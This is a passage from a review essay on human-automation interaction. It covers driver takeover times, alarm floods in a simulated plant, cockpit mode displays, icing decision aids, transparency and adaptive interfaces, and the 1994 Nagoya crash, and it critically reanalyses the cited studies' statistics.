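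Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. An experiment scores −1 whether the most automated group recovered half a second late or a minute late. Because the researchers ranked outcomes by whether they differed significantly, an experiment too small to detect a real effect scored zero.

Onnasch and colleagues found that the harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. This is plausible, because a person who still has to choose must think about what the information means. But Endsley and Kaber's results don't fit this finding well. Their participants had better awareness when the computer chose the action, and recovered worse when it carried out the action.

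Automation that saves time on average can still cause a fatal delay when it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that more automation saves an operator ten seconds on each of 1,000 routine events but adds 20 seconds to recovery the one time it fails. It saves nearly 10,000 seconds overall, but an operator who would otherwise have recovered from the failure with 15 seconds to spare now recovers five seconds too late.

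### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, accepted that the meta-analysis might describe simple laboratory tasks but doubted that it applied to complex work. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. Two of the four used military personnel, and one of those two gave them tasks outside their expertise. The other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

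Splitting the published figures along these lines shows how much the averages depend on students:

| Outcome | Average tau, four experiments without students | Average tau, the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.05 (4 experiments) | +0.66 (12 experiments) |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 0 (1 experiment) | −0.38 (8 experiments) |
| Situation awareness | 0 (3 experiments) | −0.40 (8 experiments) |

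Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear operators on complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, with four levels of procedure automation. More automation did not reliably change routine performance or workload, but it had a large positive effect on situation awareness.

However, Jamieson and Skraaning gave no result for how well the operators performed after returning to manual control. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the nuclear work showed no effect of the degree of automation but was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The missing result makes that objection fair as far as recovery is concerned, but the objection does not explain why awareness rose when the meta-analysis would predict a fall.

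Expertise could explain the difference between students and licensed operators. A student who learned a task that morning may understand it only through doing it, so automating it removes the main source of knowledge. A licensed operator already has a detailed mental model of the plant, and automating a procedure may free attention for monitoring. Expertise does not protect completely, though, since Sarter and Woods found gaps in 737 pilots' knowledge.

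More realistic tasks make the results easier to apply to real control rooms but harder to interpret. Crews in a full simulator can solve a problem in several ways, divide the work differently and correct one another. This variation can hide a real effect, especially in a small study. With 20 people in each of two groups, an experiment has only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual significance threshold. Several of the null results among experts could be missed effects. However, low statistical power is a poor explanation for the finding on nuclear operators' awareness, because the researchers detected an effect in the opposite direction.

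Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned whether designers can rank real systems by degree of automation. Several airlines initially adopted policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

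Others treat the matter as settled despite the dispute. Johnson (2025), for example, writes that research shows clear trade-offs and cites the 2014 meta-analysis. That is a reasonable summary for students doing newly learned tasks, but the main question is still open for experts. Only one of the five experiments just described, the one with air traffic controllers, reported performance after a return to manual control.

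### Taking back control of a car

Driving studies provide far more data on taking back control, because most adults can take part and a car records the moment someone brakes or steers. In a typical experiment, a car drives itself until it meets something it cannot handle, such as a blocked lane, then issues a takeover request, usually a sound, a vibration or a message.

Zhang and colleagues' (2019) meta-analysis of 129 studies found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded sooner in urgent situations, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They responded later if they were holding a device or looking at another task.

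The average takeover time does not show how much time drivers need, because people tend to take longer when they have longer. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers on how people work with automation, likewise reports slower takeovers when people are multitasking or feel no time pressure. A long takeover time may therefore mean that the driver was confused or looked around carefully before acting, while a short one may mean that the driver was ready or grabbed the wheel without looking.

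Gold and colleagues showed in a 2013 experiment that drivers who took control quickly did not necessarily know what was beside them. The drivers had either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases. But with five seconds' warning, they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots.

Awareness of surrounding traffic takes longer to build. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and relative speeds of the other cars. Accuracy about positions stopped improving at about 7 to 12 seconds, while accuracy about speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

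Smooth control can take longer still. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 15 seconds to resume control after highly automated driving, and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it fully. At 100 kilometres per hour, or about 28 metres per second, the differences amount to long stretches of road:

| What the driver has regained | Approximate time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
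| A first response | 2.7 seconds | 75 metres |
| The positions of other cars | 7–12 seconds | 195–335 metres |
| Their relative speeds | 20 seconds or more | At least 555 metres |
| Fully stable control | Up to 40 seconds | Up to 1,110 metres |

These figures come from different experiments and do not describe the stages of a single takeover. Lu and colleagues' participants, for example, watched a screen and did not steer a car. But a designer who allowed three seconds because the average driver reacts in 2.7 would be allowing only enough time for that driver to begin moving their hands or feet, and many drivers would take longer than three seconds to do so.

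Partly automated cars require the driver to watch the road throughout, which should make taking back control faster, but it is less certain that drivers do watch. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings as mixed. Glances away from the road increased markedly in some studies but not in others. Findings also differed on whether partial automation makes the driver's workload unsuitable or leaves it much the same as in manual driving.

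### When no takeover request comes

A takeover request alerts the driver to the need to take control, whereas in a silent failure the driver has to notice the hazard and realise that the car is not responding to it before acting.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers in a moving simulator. Each faced six silent failures involving hazards such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard was visible from the start in half of the events and initially hidden in the rest. The hazard or a clue to it, such as the parked vehicle, was in view for 8 to 15 seconds. Half of the participants drove by day and half by night. Some had a display showing what the car had detected, what it planned to do, or both.

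Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events in the published summary, or about 15 per cent. The summary is incomplete, since 48 drivers with six events each should give 288. When drivers did take over, they often did so late, and the average time remaining was 1.1 seconds. It was about 0.6 seconds shorter at night than by day, and about a second longer for visible hazards than for hidden ones.

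A "successful" takeover in this experiment was not necessarily a safe one. It meant that the driver had turned the wheel by more than ten degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event. Whether 1.1 seconds would have been enough depends on the speed and the braking. A car travelling at speed *v* covers a distance *vt* in time *t* and needs *v*²/2*a* to stop if it slows at a constant rate *a*. It can therefore stop before a stationary obstacle only if:

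*v ≤ 2at*

Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second. With 1.1 seconds left, the car could stop from at most 17.6 metres per second, or about 63 kilometres per hour. If the driver brakes half as hard, the limit falls to about 32 kilometres per hour. A light touch on the pedal would count as a success in the experiment at either speed.

Drivers who rated their own situation awareness higher took over more often and slightly earlier. But they gave these ratings after each event, so failing to react may have led drivers to rate their awareness lower. The display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang, He and colleagues argue that it helped indirectly by raising awareness, but that argument relies on the same ratings.

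The paper contradicts itself on night driving. Its discussion reports higher awareness at night and suggests that distrust made drivers more vigilant, but its statistics show lower awareness, along with fewer and later takeovers. At night, drivers' muscles more often showed signs of preparing to act, so the drivers may have been tense, but they did not perform better.

The experiment probably understates the danger in ordinary driving, because every participant had practised a silent failure beforehand and then met another roughly every five minutes, which left little time for complacency to develop. Other researchers have compared conditions more directly. Wang, He and colleagues report that drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly to silent steering failures in a study by Louw and colleagues, and that drivers braked later in silent failures than in manual driving in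 a study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues.

### Watching a car and watching a drone

Some vehicles are easier to supervise remotely than others. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared an automated car with a drone. Their 18 participants, all postgraduates or research staff, watched up to three other vehicles converge on their own vehicle. They then reported, with no time limit, how many there were, where they came from and in what order.

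After every trial, participants rated their awareness and workload on standard questionnaires. When they used only the screens, their average awareness rating was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, and their average workload rating was 4.7 for the car and 5.4 for the drone. The published analysis does not cover how accurately they located the hazards.

The awareness score needs care, because the questionnaire calculates it from three kinds of rating:

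*awareness = understanding + supply − demand*

Supply is the attention a person has available, and demand is the attention the situation requires. A harder task therefore lowers the score even if the person understands it equally well. Understanding and demand each have three questions and supply has four, so the published averages show where the drop of 5.3 points came from:

*understanding: 3 × (4.30 − 4.99) = −2.1*

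*supply: 4 × (5.09 − 4.50) = +2.4*

*demand: −3 × (5.76 − 3.90) = −5.6*

The total awareness score fell for the drone scenes because participants rated demand higher. They also reported understanding these scenes less well, but their higher ratings for supply more than offset this. The lower awareness score therefore mostly reflects that participants found the drone harder to watch. The link that Wang, Xing and colleagues report between workload and demand is also unsurprising, because the two questionnaires cover similar things.

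Participants also used a vest that vibrated to indicate where each hazard was. They rated their awareness of the drone's surroundings at 21.5 with the vest and no screens, compared with 16.0 with screens alone. This difference is easier to explain if the score partly measures effort than if it measures only how much people know about a scene, because the vest gave them each hazard's direction without any searching.

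The experiment also cannot separate the type of vehicle from the difficulty of the task. Hazards could come from 14 positions around the drone, at three heights, but from eight positions around the car, all on one level. A car at a crowded junction might be harder to monitor than a drone in an empty sky.

### Responding to alarms in a simulated plant

The car and drone trials lasted seconds and had no penalty for a slow answer. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested people over longer periods and with consequences for the simulated plant. They recruited 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87. Each participant dealt with three faults:

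- The automatic pressure control on a tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the gas supply by hand.
- The main gas supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly.
- A cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor during an alarm flood, and the participant had to keep the temperature under control for 18 minutes.

Amazu and colleagues divided the participants into four groups with increasing support. The first had unfiltered alarms and paper procedures. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected faults early and suggested steps to recover. The simulator recorded response times, the number of alarms, the displays people opened and whether they kept the plant safe.

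Nearly everyone coped with the first fault, and most coped with the second. The alarm flood was much harder. Amazu and colleagues used two statistical models to estimate the chance of success in each group, and for the flood the models disagreed about which kind of support was best:

| Support during the alarm flood | Success, Bayesian network | Success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
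| Filtered alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures and AI advice | 31% | 45% |

In the Bayesian network analysis, the group with filtered alarms and paper procedures did best, and each further tool made performance worse. But in the logistic regression, which used the same participants, each tool helped a little. Because the results conflict, they provide little evidence about the value of on-screen procedures or AI advice in an alarm flood.

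Direct comparisons between the groups support a more cautious conclusion. Filtering the alarms significantly reduced errors during the flood (*p* = 0.034), but this was one of 31 comparisons between the first two groups, and chance alone would produce one or two results below 0.05 in that many. Adding on-screen procedures or AI advice did not significantly change the error rate. The AI system had clearly shortened reaction and recovery times for the two easier faults, but its benefit was less certain during the flood, when people most needed help.

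In the Bayesian network, the number of alarms was the best predictor of failure. That is consistent with overload, but mistakes also set off more alarms, so the alarms may partly result from failure. The alarm flood also came with a different fault in a different part of the plant. To isolate the effect of the alarms, Amazu and colleagues would have had to give people the same cooling fault with and without the flood.

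The results may not carry over to experienced operators, who might recognise a cooling fault from its first few alarms and ignore the rest. The experiment also did not test the surprise of discovering during the alarm flood that the AI adviser was wrong, because the faults were in the plant and its controls and the adviser kept working.

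## Experiments on displays, explanations and alerts

Woods and Sarter argued that showing operators more data is not enough to keep them from discovering too late what their automation is doing, because people cannot always use the data in front of them. Data availability means only that the information is present somewhere, whereas observability means that people can easily extract its meaning. Observability requires a display that helps them look in the right place at the right time. One pilot said of the mode annunciator that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it".

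### What a display needs to show

The Boeing 777 provides an example of data that are available but hard to use. Its automation can control airspeed in two ways: the automatic throttle can change the thrust, or the autopilot can raise or lower the nose. Li, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, list the steps a pilot must take to find out which of these is happening:

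1. Read the throttle mode.
2. Work out whether that mode controls speed, since the automatic throttle can be engaged without doing so.
3. If it does not, read the mode that controls climb and descent.
4. Work out whether that mode controls speed.
5. Check that the autopilot is engaged.

All of this information is on one display, but the pilot has to read and combine several abbreviations that appear some distance from the airspeed. On Asiana 214, the pilot flying needed to know that nothing was controlling the speed.

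Woods and Sarter proposed that new displays should do the following:

- Make changes of state noticeable, not just the current state.
- Show what should happen next, and when.
- Let pilots spot an abnormal pattern at a glance, without reading each item.
- Indicate that the automation is having growing difficulty before a person has to take over.

They also suggested a demanding test of observability, which is whether a display helps people notice things they were not looking for.

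The moving map, which shows an aircraft's position and route from above, was their model of a good display. They thought a side view of the climb or descent would help in the same way but would be harder to design. At Strasbourg, the aircraft was covering about 18,700 feet per minute over the ground and descending at 3,300, so its path sloped down at about 10 degrees:

*arctan(3,300 ÷ 18,700) ≈ 10°*

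A side view with equal scales would have shown the predicted path as three times as steep as the intended 3.3 degrees, and a pilot could have seen that without having to interpret two small digits.

Aircraft icing shows why operators need a separate signal when difficulty is growing. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) simulated a small airliner flying level as ice built up. In one case, the angle at which the wing met the air rose by only 1.2 degrees in five minutes. In another set of simulations, the autopilot held its altitude even in the most severe icing, so a pilot checking only the altitude would not have seen that speed was falling and the margin before a stall was shrinking.

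Woods and Sarter considered an alarm at a fixed limit a poor solution because designers often set the limit too early or too late. A sound that plays whenever the automation adjusts the controls would mostly signal normal activity. They preferred feedback that increases in stages as the automation approaches the limit of what it can do. They also warned against adding a new indication for each problem, since the extra symbols and sounds would make it harder for the crew to find what matters.

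### Tests of a redesigned mode display

Li and colleagues tested a version of the 777's main flight display that put a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it. The standard display highlights a new mode for ten seconds, but only in the row of abbreviations at the top, which pilots often don't check.

Twenty participants, with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying experience, watched a recorded approach to London Gatwick with each version of the display. They had to call out every change of 10 knots in speed or 100 feet in altitude, and every change on the mode annunciator. They called out an average of 3.5 mode changes with the standard display and 4.8 with the borders. If the maximum was the six changes in the published sequence, detection rose from about 58 to 80 per cent.

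The published p-value for this result, 0.023, does not match the test statistic of 5.64, which for 20 people gives a p-value well below 0.001. The statistic agrees with the averages, so the published p-value is probably wrong and understates the evidence for better detection. Participants also rated the task as less mentally demanding with the borders (51 compared with 58 on a 100-point scale).

Li and colleagues found that the borders cut the time participants' eyes rested on one spot by about a sixth. They concluded that the borders shortened response times, but they did not measure how long participants took to call out a change. Shorter glances may mean the display was easier to read, but a pilot can look briefly at a display and still respond late.

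The participants also knew they had to watch for mode changes, so the experiment did not test whether the borders would alert a pilot who was not expecting a change. They saw the same recording twice and could not control the aircraft. Most importantly, they only had to notice that the text had changed, not explain what the change meant or decide what to do. A border might not help pilots who look at a mode without working out its consequences, as some did in the Boeing 747 eye-tracking study.

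The border meets some of Woods and Sarter's criteria. It makes a change easier to see and lets a pilot check at a glance whether the automation is controlling the speed. It does not show how the automation is controlling the speed or what it will do next. Still, seeing the border around the airspeed disappear might have been enough to warn a pilot in the Asiana crew's position.

Alerts can also be designed to be visible to pilots who are looking elsewhere. Bragg and colleagues cite research by Nikolic and Sarter which found that, in visually busy settings such as cockpits, the most effective visual alert extends horizontally across the pilot's forward view. Bragg and colleagues used this idea in a proposed icing display, in which a strip along the instruments would light up and then extend around the affected reading, directing the pilot to the problem.

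### Sometimes the advice is wrong

A pilot who has noticed a problem still has to choose the right action. Ice can make this difficult because it can stall either the wing or the tailplane, and using the recovery for one on the other can make the situation worse. If the wing stalls, the pilot should normally lower the nose and add power. If the tailplane stalls, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot should normally pull back and reduce the flap setting.

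Pilots often have little evidence about where ice has formed on the aircraft. Bragg and colleagues surveyed regional airline pilots, and 93 per cent of the 386 who replied said they relied mainly on sight to detect ice. But pilots cannot always see the tail, and they may not look unless they already suspect ice. Only about 6 per cent of the pilots who received the survey replied, so the exact figure may not be representative.

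Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two displays meant to help pilots respond to icing. A status display showed where the ice was and left the pilot to choose a response, while a command display told the pilot what to do. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had the status display, one had the command display, and one had neither.

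Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, which reproduced the shaking that ice can cause in the airframe or the controls. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had none. Sarter and Schroeder also varied when the ice appeared, how familiar the condition was and whether the pilot used the autopilot. The displays gave correct information 70 per cent of the time.

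Correct information helped pilots in both groups, while wrong information left them worse off than pilots who had no display. Bragg and colleagues published a chart of how often the aircraft stalled:

| Information | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Correct | 18% |
| Wrong | 89% |

The chart does not separate the two displays. A rough calculation shows how the figures combine when the information is right 70 per cent of the time:

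*0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%*

So although the displays were right more than twice as often as they were wrong, pilots using them would have stalled more often than pilots without them. The same figures give the accuracy *r* at which the displays would start to reduce stalls overall:

*18r + 89(1 − r) = 30, so r ≈ 0.83*

This threshold is only an illustration. The figure for wrong information is exactly eight-ninths in the original chart, so it could come from as few as nine approaches. The calculation also assumes that pilots would react to an error the same way however reliable the display was. Pilots would probably trust a display that was right 95 per cent of the time more than one that was right 70 per cent, and might be even less likely to question its mistakes.

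Wrong information did the most harm when it came from the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A pilot who sees "ice on the tail" can check it against how the aircraft is behaving before choosing an action. An instruction alone gives the pilot less to check, and in an unfamiliar situation the pilot may not know which symptoms would contradict it. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

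Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, drew a more conditional conclusion from the same experiment. They suggested that commands may be better when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even if some commands are wrong. They favoured a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot has more time. But a stall caused by ice is both urgent and dangerous to mishandle, so their advice does not settle which display to use in the situation they studied.

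### Showing how sure the machine is

Telling pilots when to doubt an aid's advice is one way to reduce the harm when that advice is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw the system's continually updated estimate of how well it could currently do its job.

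The pilots who saw the updated estimate had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they were better at judging the aid's accuracy.

The stall rates from the earlier experiment help to explain why this works. Suppose that an aid is right 90 per cent of the time on half of its approaches and 50 per cent of the time on the other half, so its overall accuracy is still 70 per cent. Pilots who always follow it would stall on about 39 per cent of approaches. If they follow it only when it is 90 per cent accurate, they would stall on about 25 per cent of those approaches and 30 per cent of the rest:

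*(25% + 30%) ÷ 2 ≈ 28%*

The aid is no more accurate than before, but it now reduces stalls slightly because pilots know when to ignore it.

This benefit depends on the confidence estimate being accurate. A high confidence estimate for a wrong diagnosis would encourage pilots to follow bad advice, and the conditions that cause diagnostic errors might also distort the estimate. Both of McGuirl and Sarter's groups had the aid, so the comparison does not show whether either did better than pilots without it would have.

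### When explanations help

A confidence estimate is a simple form of transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened 1,575 unique papers and reviewed 17 experiments that compared different degrees of transparency. About half involved military tasks, such as supervising drones.

Eight of the studies used a model that divides transparency into levels roughly matching those of situation awareness. In one experiment, a robotic member of an infantry squad could display its current resources, then its priorities, then how its actions would affect its future resources.

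van de Merwe and colleagues found a generally beneficial trend. Transparency seemed to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. The evidence was less favourable when people only monitored the machine. One possible reason is that a person who has to accept or reject a proposal can use the explanation straight away, while someone who is only watching has no immediate decision to apply it to.

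The results varied considerably with the task and how designers presented the information. The review recorded whether each outcome improved, worsened or stayed the same, but not whether the effects were large enough to matter. Van de Merwe and colleagues also discuss an earlier review of five experiments in which more transparency did not consistently improve performance. In one of those experiments, people's pupil size showed signs of extra mental effort.

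In control-room experiments, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*) found that transparency helped when the automation controlled individual plant components. Their third experiment did not reproduce the benefits when the automation carried out the steps of a procedure. They concluded that transparency can compensate for hidden automatic actions at the component level, but cautioned against assuming the same for automation that acts more like an independent agent.

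That result is awkward because people arguably need explanations most from machines that carry out long sequences of actions. A display can show directly whether a pump is running. To follow an automated procedure, an operator must also know which step the automation has reached, why it chose that step and what it will do if the step fails. Showing all of this takes more space on the display and gives the operator more to read.

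Reading takes time that the operator may not have. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words per minute, a 20-word explanation takes five seconds. It saves the operator time overall only if it shortens diagnosis by more than five seconds or prevents a wrong action. In the simulated silent failures described earlier, drivers had a hazard or a clue to it in view for 8 to 15 seconds. A five-second explanation would have taken a third to nearly two-thirds of that time.

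The experiments with time limits provide little evidence that explanations reliably help in the last few seconds. Neither the display in that driving experiment nor the AI advice during an alarm flood at a simulated chemical plant clearly improved people's responses. These studies tested different kinds of information, so a simpler or better-timed explanation might still help.

Explanations may be more useful before an emergency than during one. A pilot who learns in cruise that the autopilot will begin descending in two minutes has time to compare this with the plan. Once the aircraft has flown past its descent point, the same information can only explain the surprise.

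People also need a way to act on an explanation. Woods and Sarter criticised systems that make the user either leave the whole job to the machine or take it over completely. The user may understand exactly what is wrong with the machine's plan but can correct it only by taking on all the work, possibly while the situation is getting worse. They argued that users should be able to redirect the automation and keep working with it.

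### Warnings that people do not hear

Designers often use sound for urgent warnings because a person can hear it while looking elsewhere. But people who are concentrating hard may fail to notice even a clear sound, an effect known as inattentional deafness. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2014) tested 28 pilots in a flight simulator, where an alarm sounded during landing. When the pilots also had to deal with windshear, a sudden change in the wind, 11 did not report the alarm or respond to it properly. All 28 noticed it without windshear.

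This result suggests another possible reason why crews in some accidents did not respond to a warning. The Air France 447 crew may have heard the stall warning and disbelieved it, or they may have been too absorbed to take it in. The cockpit recording shows that the warning sounded, but not which of these happened. The distinction matters for design because better training on what the alarm means would not help a pilot who never became aware of it.

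Adding sound can also distract operators. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Donmez and colleagues in which continuous sounds informed people about one task but interfered with others. Woods and Sarter similarly argue that when a loud alert sounds during a difficult manoeuvre, the crew may first try to silence it.

In most cockpits, pilots receive less information through touch than through sight or hearing. Bragg and colleagues describe a simulator study in which 24 pilots, in three groups, received vibrations that indicated when ice began to form, where it was and how severe. The researchers looked for interference with existing visual and auditory signals and considered the results promising. Vibration may therefore help a pilot notice a problem, but it can convey only a few distinct messages, so the pilot would still need another source for the details.

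### Alerts that leave out what people already know

Spoken alerts have a further problem, because a system can say only one thing at a time. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested whether a voice assistant could use its limited speaking time better by accounting for what the listener already knew.

The researchers recruited 120 people online and analysed data from 114. Each participant watched 24 changing numbers, six for each of four delivery drones, and clicked on any number that reached a critical value. A scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. The numbers did not change colour or flash, so participants had to read the value or understand an alert. Before each scene, a briefing told them about either 75 per cent or 30 per cent of the problems to come.

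One group had an ordinary assistant that announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose. Once it had used up its speaking time, it only beeped. The other group's assistant used a model of what the participant knew to choose which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail. If the briefing had already covered drone 3's battery, the alert might be just "battery low", which left more time for another problem.

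Participants with the selective assistant detected 85.8 per cent of problems, compared with 78.5 per cent for the other group, a gain of 7.3 percentage points. They were better at telling real problems from normal readings and did not simply click more often. Most of the gain came from scenes with little briefing:

| Briefing before the scene | Ordinary assistant | Selective assistant |
|---|---|---|
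| Covered 75% of problems | 82.4% detected | 85.7% detected |
| Covered 30% of problems | 74.5% detected | 86.0% detected |

The difference was not statistically significant when people had a full briefing. With little briefing, they also found problems about half a second sooner with the selective assistant.

After a short alert ended, participants took 620 milliseconds longer to find the right number than after a full alert. But the short alerts were 1,148 milliseconds shorter, so measured from the start of the alert, participants still responded about half a second sooner. They eventually found a correct number after 95.3 per cent of short alerts and 97.9 per cent of full ones. When a short alert could refer to several problems at once, however, they more often missed some of them.

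The choice of which problems to announce probably mattered more than the wording. The selective assistant announced 94 per cent of the problems that the briefing had left out, while the ordinary one announced 38 per cent. The ordinary assistant had also run out of speaking time before the last problems appeared, and announced none of them. These late problems made up less than 9 per cent of the total, but the published figures show that they account for about half of the gain:

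*late problems: (333 × 89.5%) − (332 × 47.3%) ≈ 141 more detected*

*all problems: 3,329 − 3,048 = 281 more detected*

The ordinary assistant was therefore a fairly weak comparison. A simpler system that announced every problem in full, starting with those missing from the briefing, might have achieved much of the same improvement. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the selection, timing and wording all differed, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

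Better detection also did not lead to a more accurate overall picture. After each scene, participants marked which of the 24 readings they thought had become critical. The average error was almost the same in both groups, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance. However, with the selective assistant, errors fell faster over the session and accuracy depended less on how much the briefing had covered.

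Participants may have used each alert to find a number and then forgotten it. One wrote that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Alternatively, they may never have built an overall picture. Forgetting does little harm if each problem is over once the operator clicks, but it matters if someone else has to take over, as the first officer did on Lion Air 610.

### Systems that adapt to the operator

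Das and colleagues' assistant worked from a reliable estimate of what each person knew, because the researchers had written the briefings. In normal use, a system would have to infer what its user had noticed, understood and remembered. If it wrongly inferred that a pilot knew about a problem, it might leave out an alert the pilot needed.

Some researchers hope to make this estimate from signals in the operator's body. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) studied 31 people, only seven of whom had flown an aircraft. The participants wore sensors for heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and electrical activity and blood oxygen in the brain. They spent 24 minutes on simplified flying tasks, including monitoring gauges, managing fuel and taking over from an autopilot when it failed.

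The researchers paused the task 12 times, hid the displays and asked 18 yes-or-no questions. Six tested perception, six tested comprehension and six tested projection. They then used the sensor data to predict people's scores, and measured success with a statistic called *Q*²:

*Q² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)*

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The results were 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total score. Even the best result is modest, because at 0.36 the typical error was still about 80 per cent as large as it would be from guessing the average every time (√(1 − 0.36) = 0.8).

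Smith and colleagues suggest that a display could add alerts when perception is poor, combine information when comprehension is poor, and add predictions when projection is poor. The zero for comprehension is particularly limiting because it means their sensors gave no useful indication of when to combine information. The six comprehension questions may have been too few for a precise score, but a practical system would also need estimates much more often than once every two minutes.

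*Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes an inverted U-shaped relationship between workload and performance, in which people perform best under moderate workload and make more errors when they have too little or too much to do. A system that detects only poor performance therefore cannot tell whether an operator is bored and needs more work or is overloaded and needs less.

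Adaptation may itself cause surprise. If software hides part of a display or takes over a task because the operator's pulse has changed, it makes an indirect mode change. The operator has not asked for this, may not know the rule behind it and cannot see most of the signals that triggered it, so all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise could easily be present.

Smith and colleagues proposed a system that would gradually return tasks to operators as their awareness declined, to keep them involved. If awareness became critically low, the system would take tasks over instead. Near that threshold, a small error in estimating awareness could cause the system to give an operator a task and take it back moments later.

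Even a fairly accurate detector would often adapt at the wrong time, because overload is uncommon in routine work. Suppose that an operator is overloaded for three minutes in an hour, and that the system checks once a minute. If it detects 80 per cent of the overloaded minutes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, it will flag about eight minutes:

*(3 × 0.8) + (57 × 0.1) = 2.4 + 5.7 = 8.1*

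Nearly six of those eight changes would occur when the operator was coping well. The numbers are invented, but hospital alarms and the Patriot's classifications raise the same problem.

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, propose a system for remotely supervised ships that would estimate the operator's state and adjust what it explains and when. They expect this to reduce mental load and make takeovers faster, but they drew the framework from other studies and did not test it. To find out whether such a system helps, researchers would have to count the surprises its adjustments cause as well as those they prevent.

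Requiring the operator's approval before the system changes anything could reduce the risk, but it would give an overloaded operator another message to read and answer. Changing only how much detail an alert contains seems safer than reassigning tasks. An unnecessary detail takes a second or two to read, while an unexpected change of control may leave the operator thinking that the machine is doing a job it has assigned to the operator.

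## Approval rules and the service record of automatic protection

Regulators began to address automation surprise seriously after an Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. Their rules now require aircraft makers to show that crews can understand and correct the equipment, but there is no reliable measure of how many surprises the rules have prevented. For emergencies that leave a pilot only seconds to respond, engineers have also built systems that act on their own or tell the pilot exactly what to do.

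### Nagoya and the 1996 report

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300-600 was hand-flying an approach to Nagoya when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands a climb away from the runway. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which was in go-around mode, while the first officer kept pushing the control column forward to continue the landing. The autopilot counteracted this by moving the horizontal stabiliser from about 5 to 12 degrees nose-up.

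Pushing the column lowers the nose in manual flight, but with the autopilot in go-around mode it also made the autopilot trim the stabiliser to raise the nose. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the stabiliser stayed where it was. An automatic stall protection then added thrust, which raised the nose further. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled, and 264 of the 271 people aboard died. Airbus had already offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed the column hard enough in go-around mode above 400 feet, but the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

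*The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), by a team set up by the US regulator, the FAA, covers highly automated airliners from four manufacturers and records concern about mode awareness for every type studied. The team drew on accidents, incident reports, research and meetings with airlines and manufacturers, so it could show that the problem was widespread but not how often it occurred.

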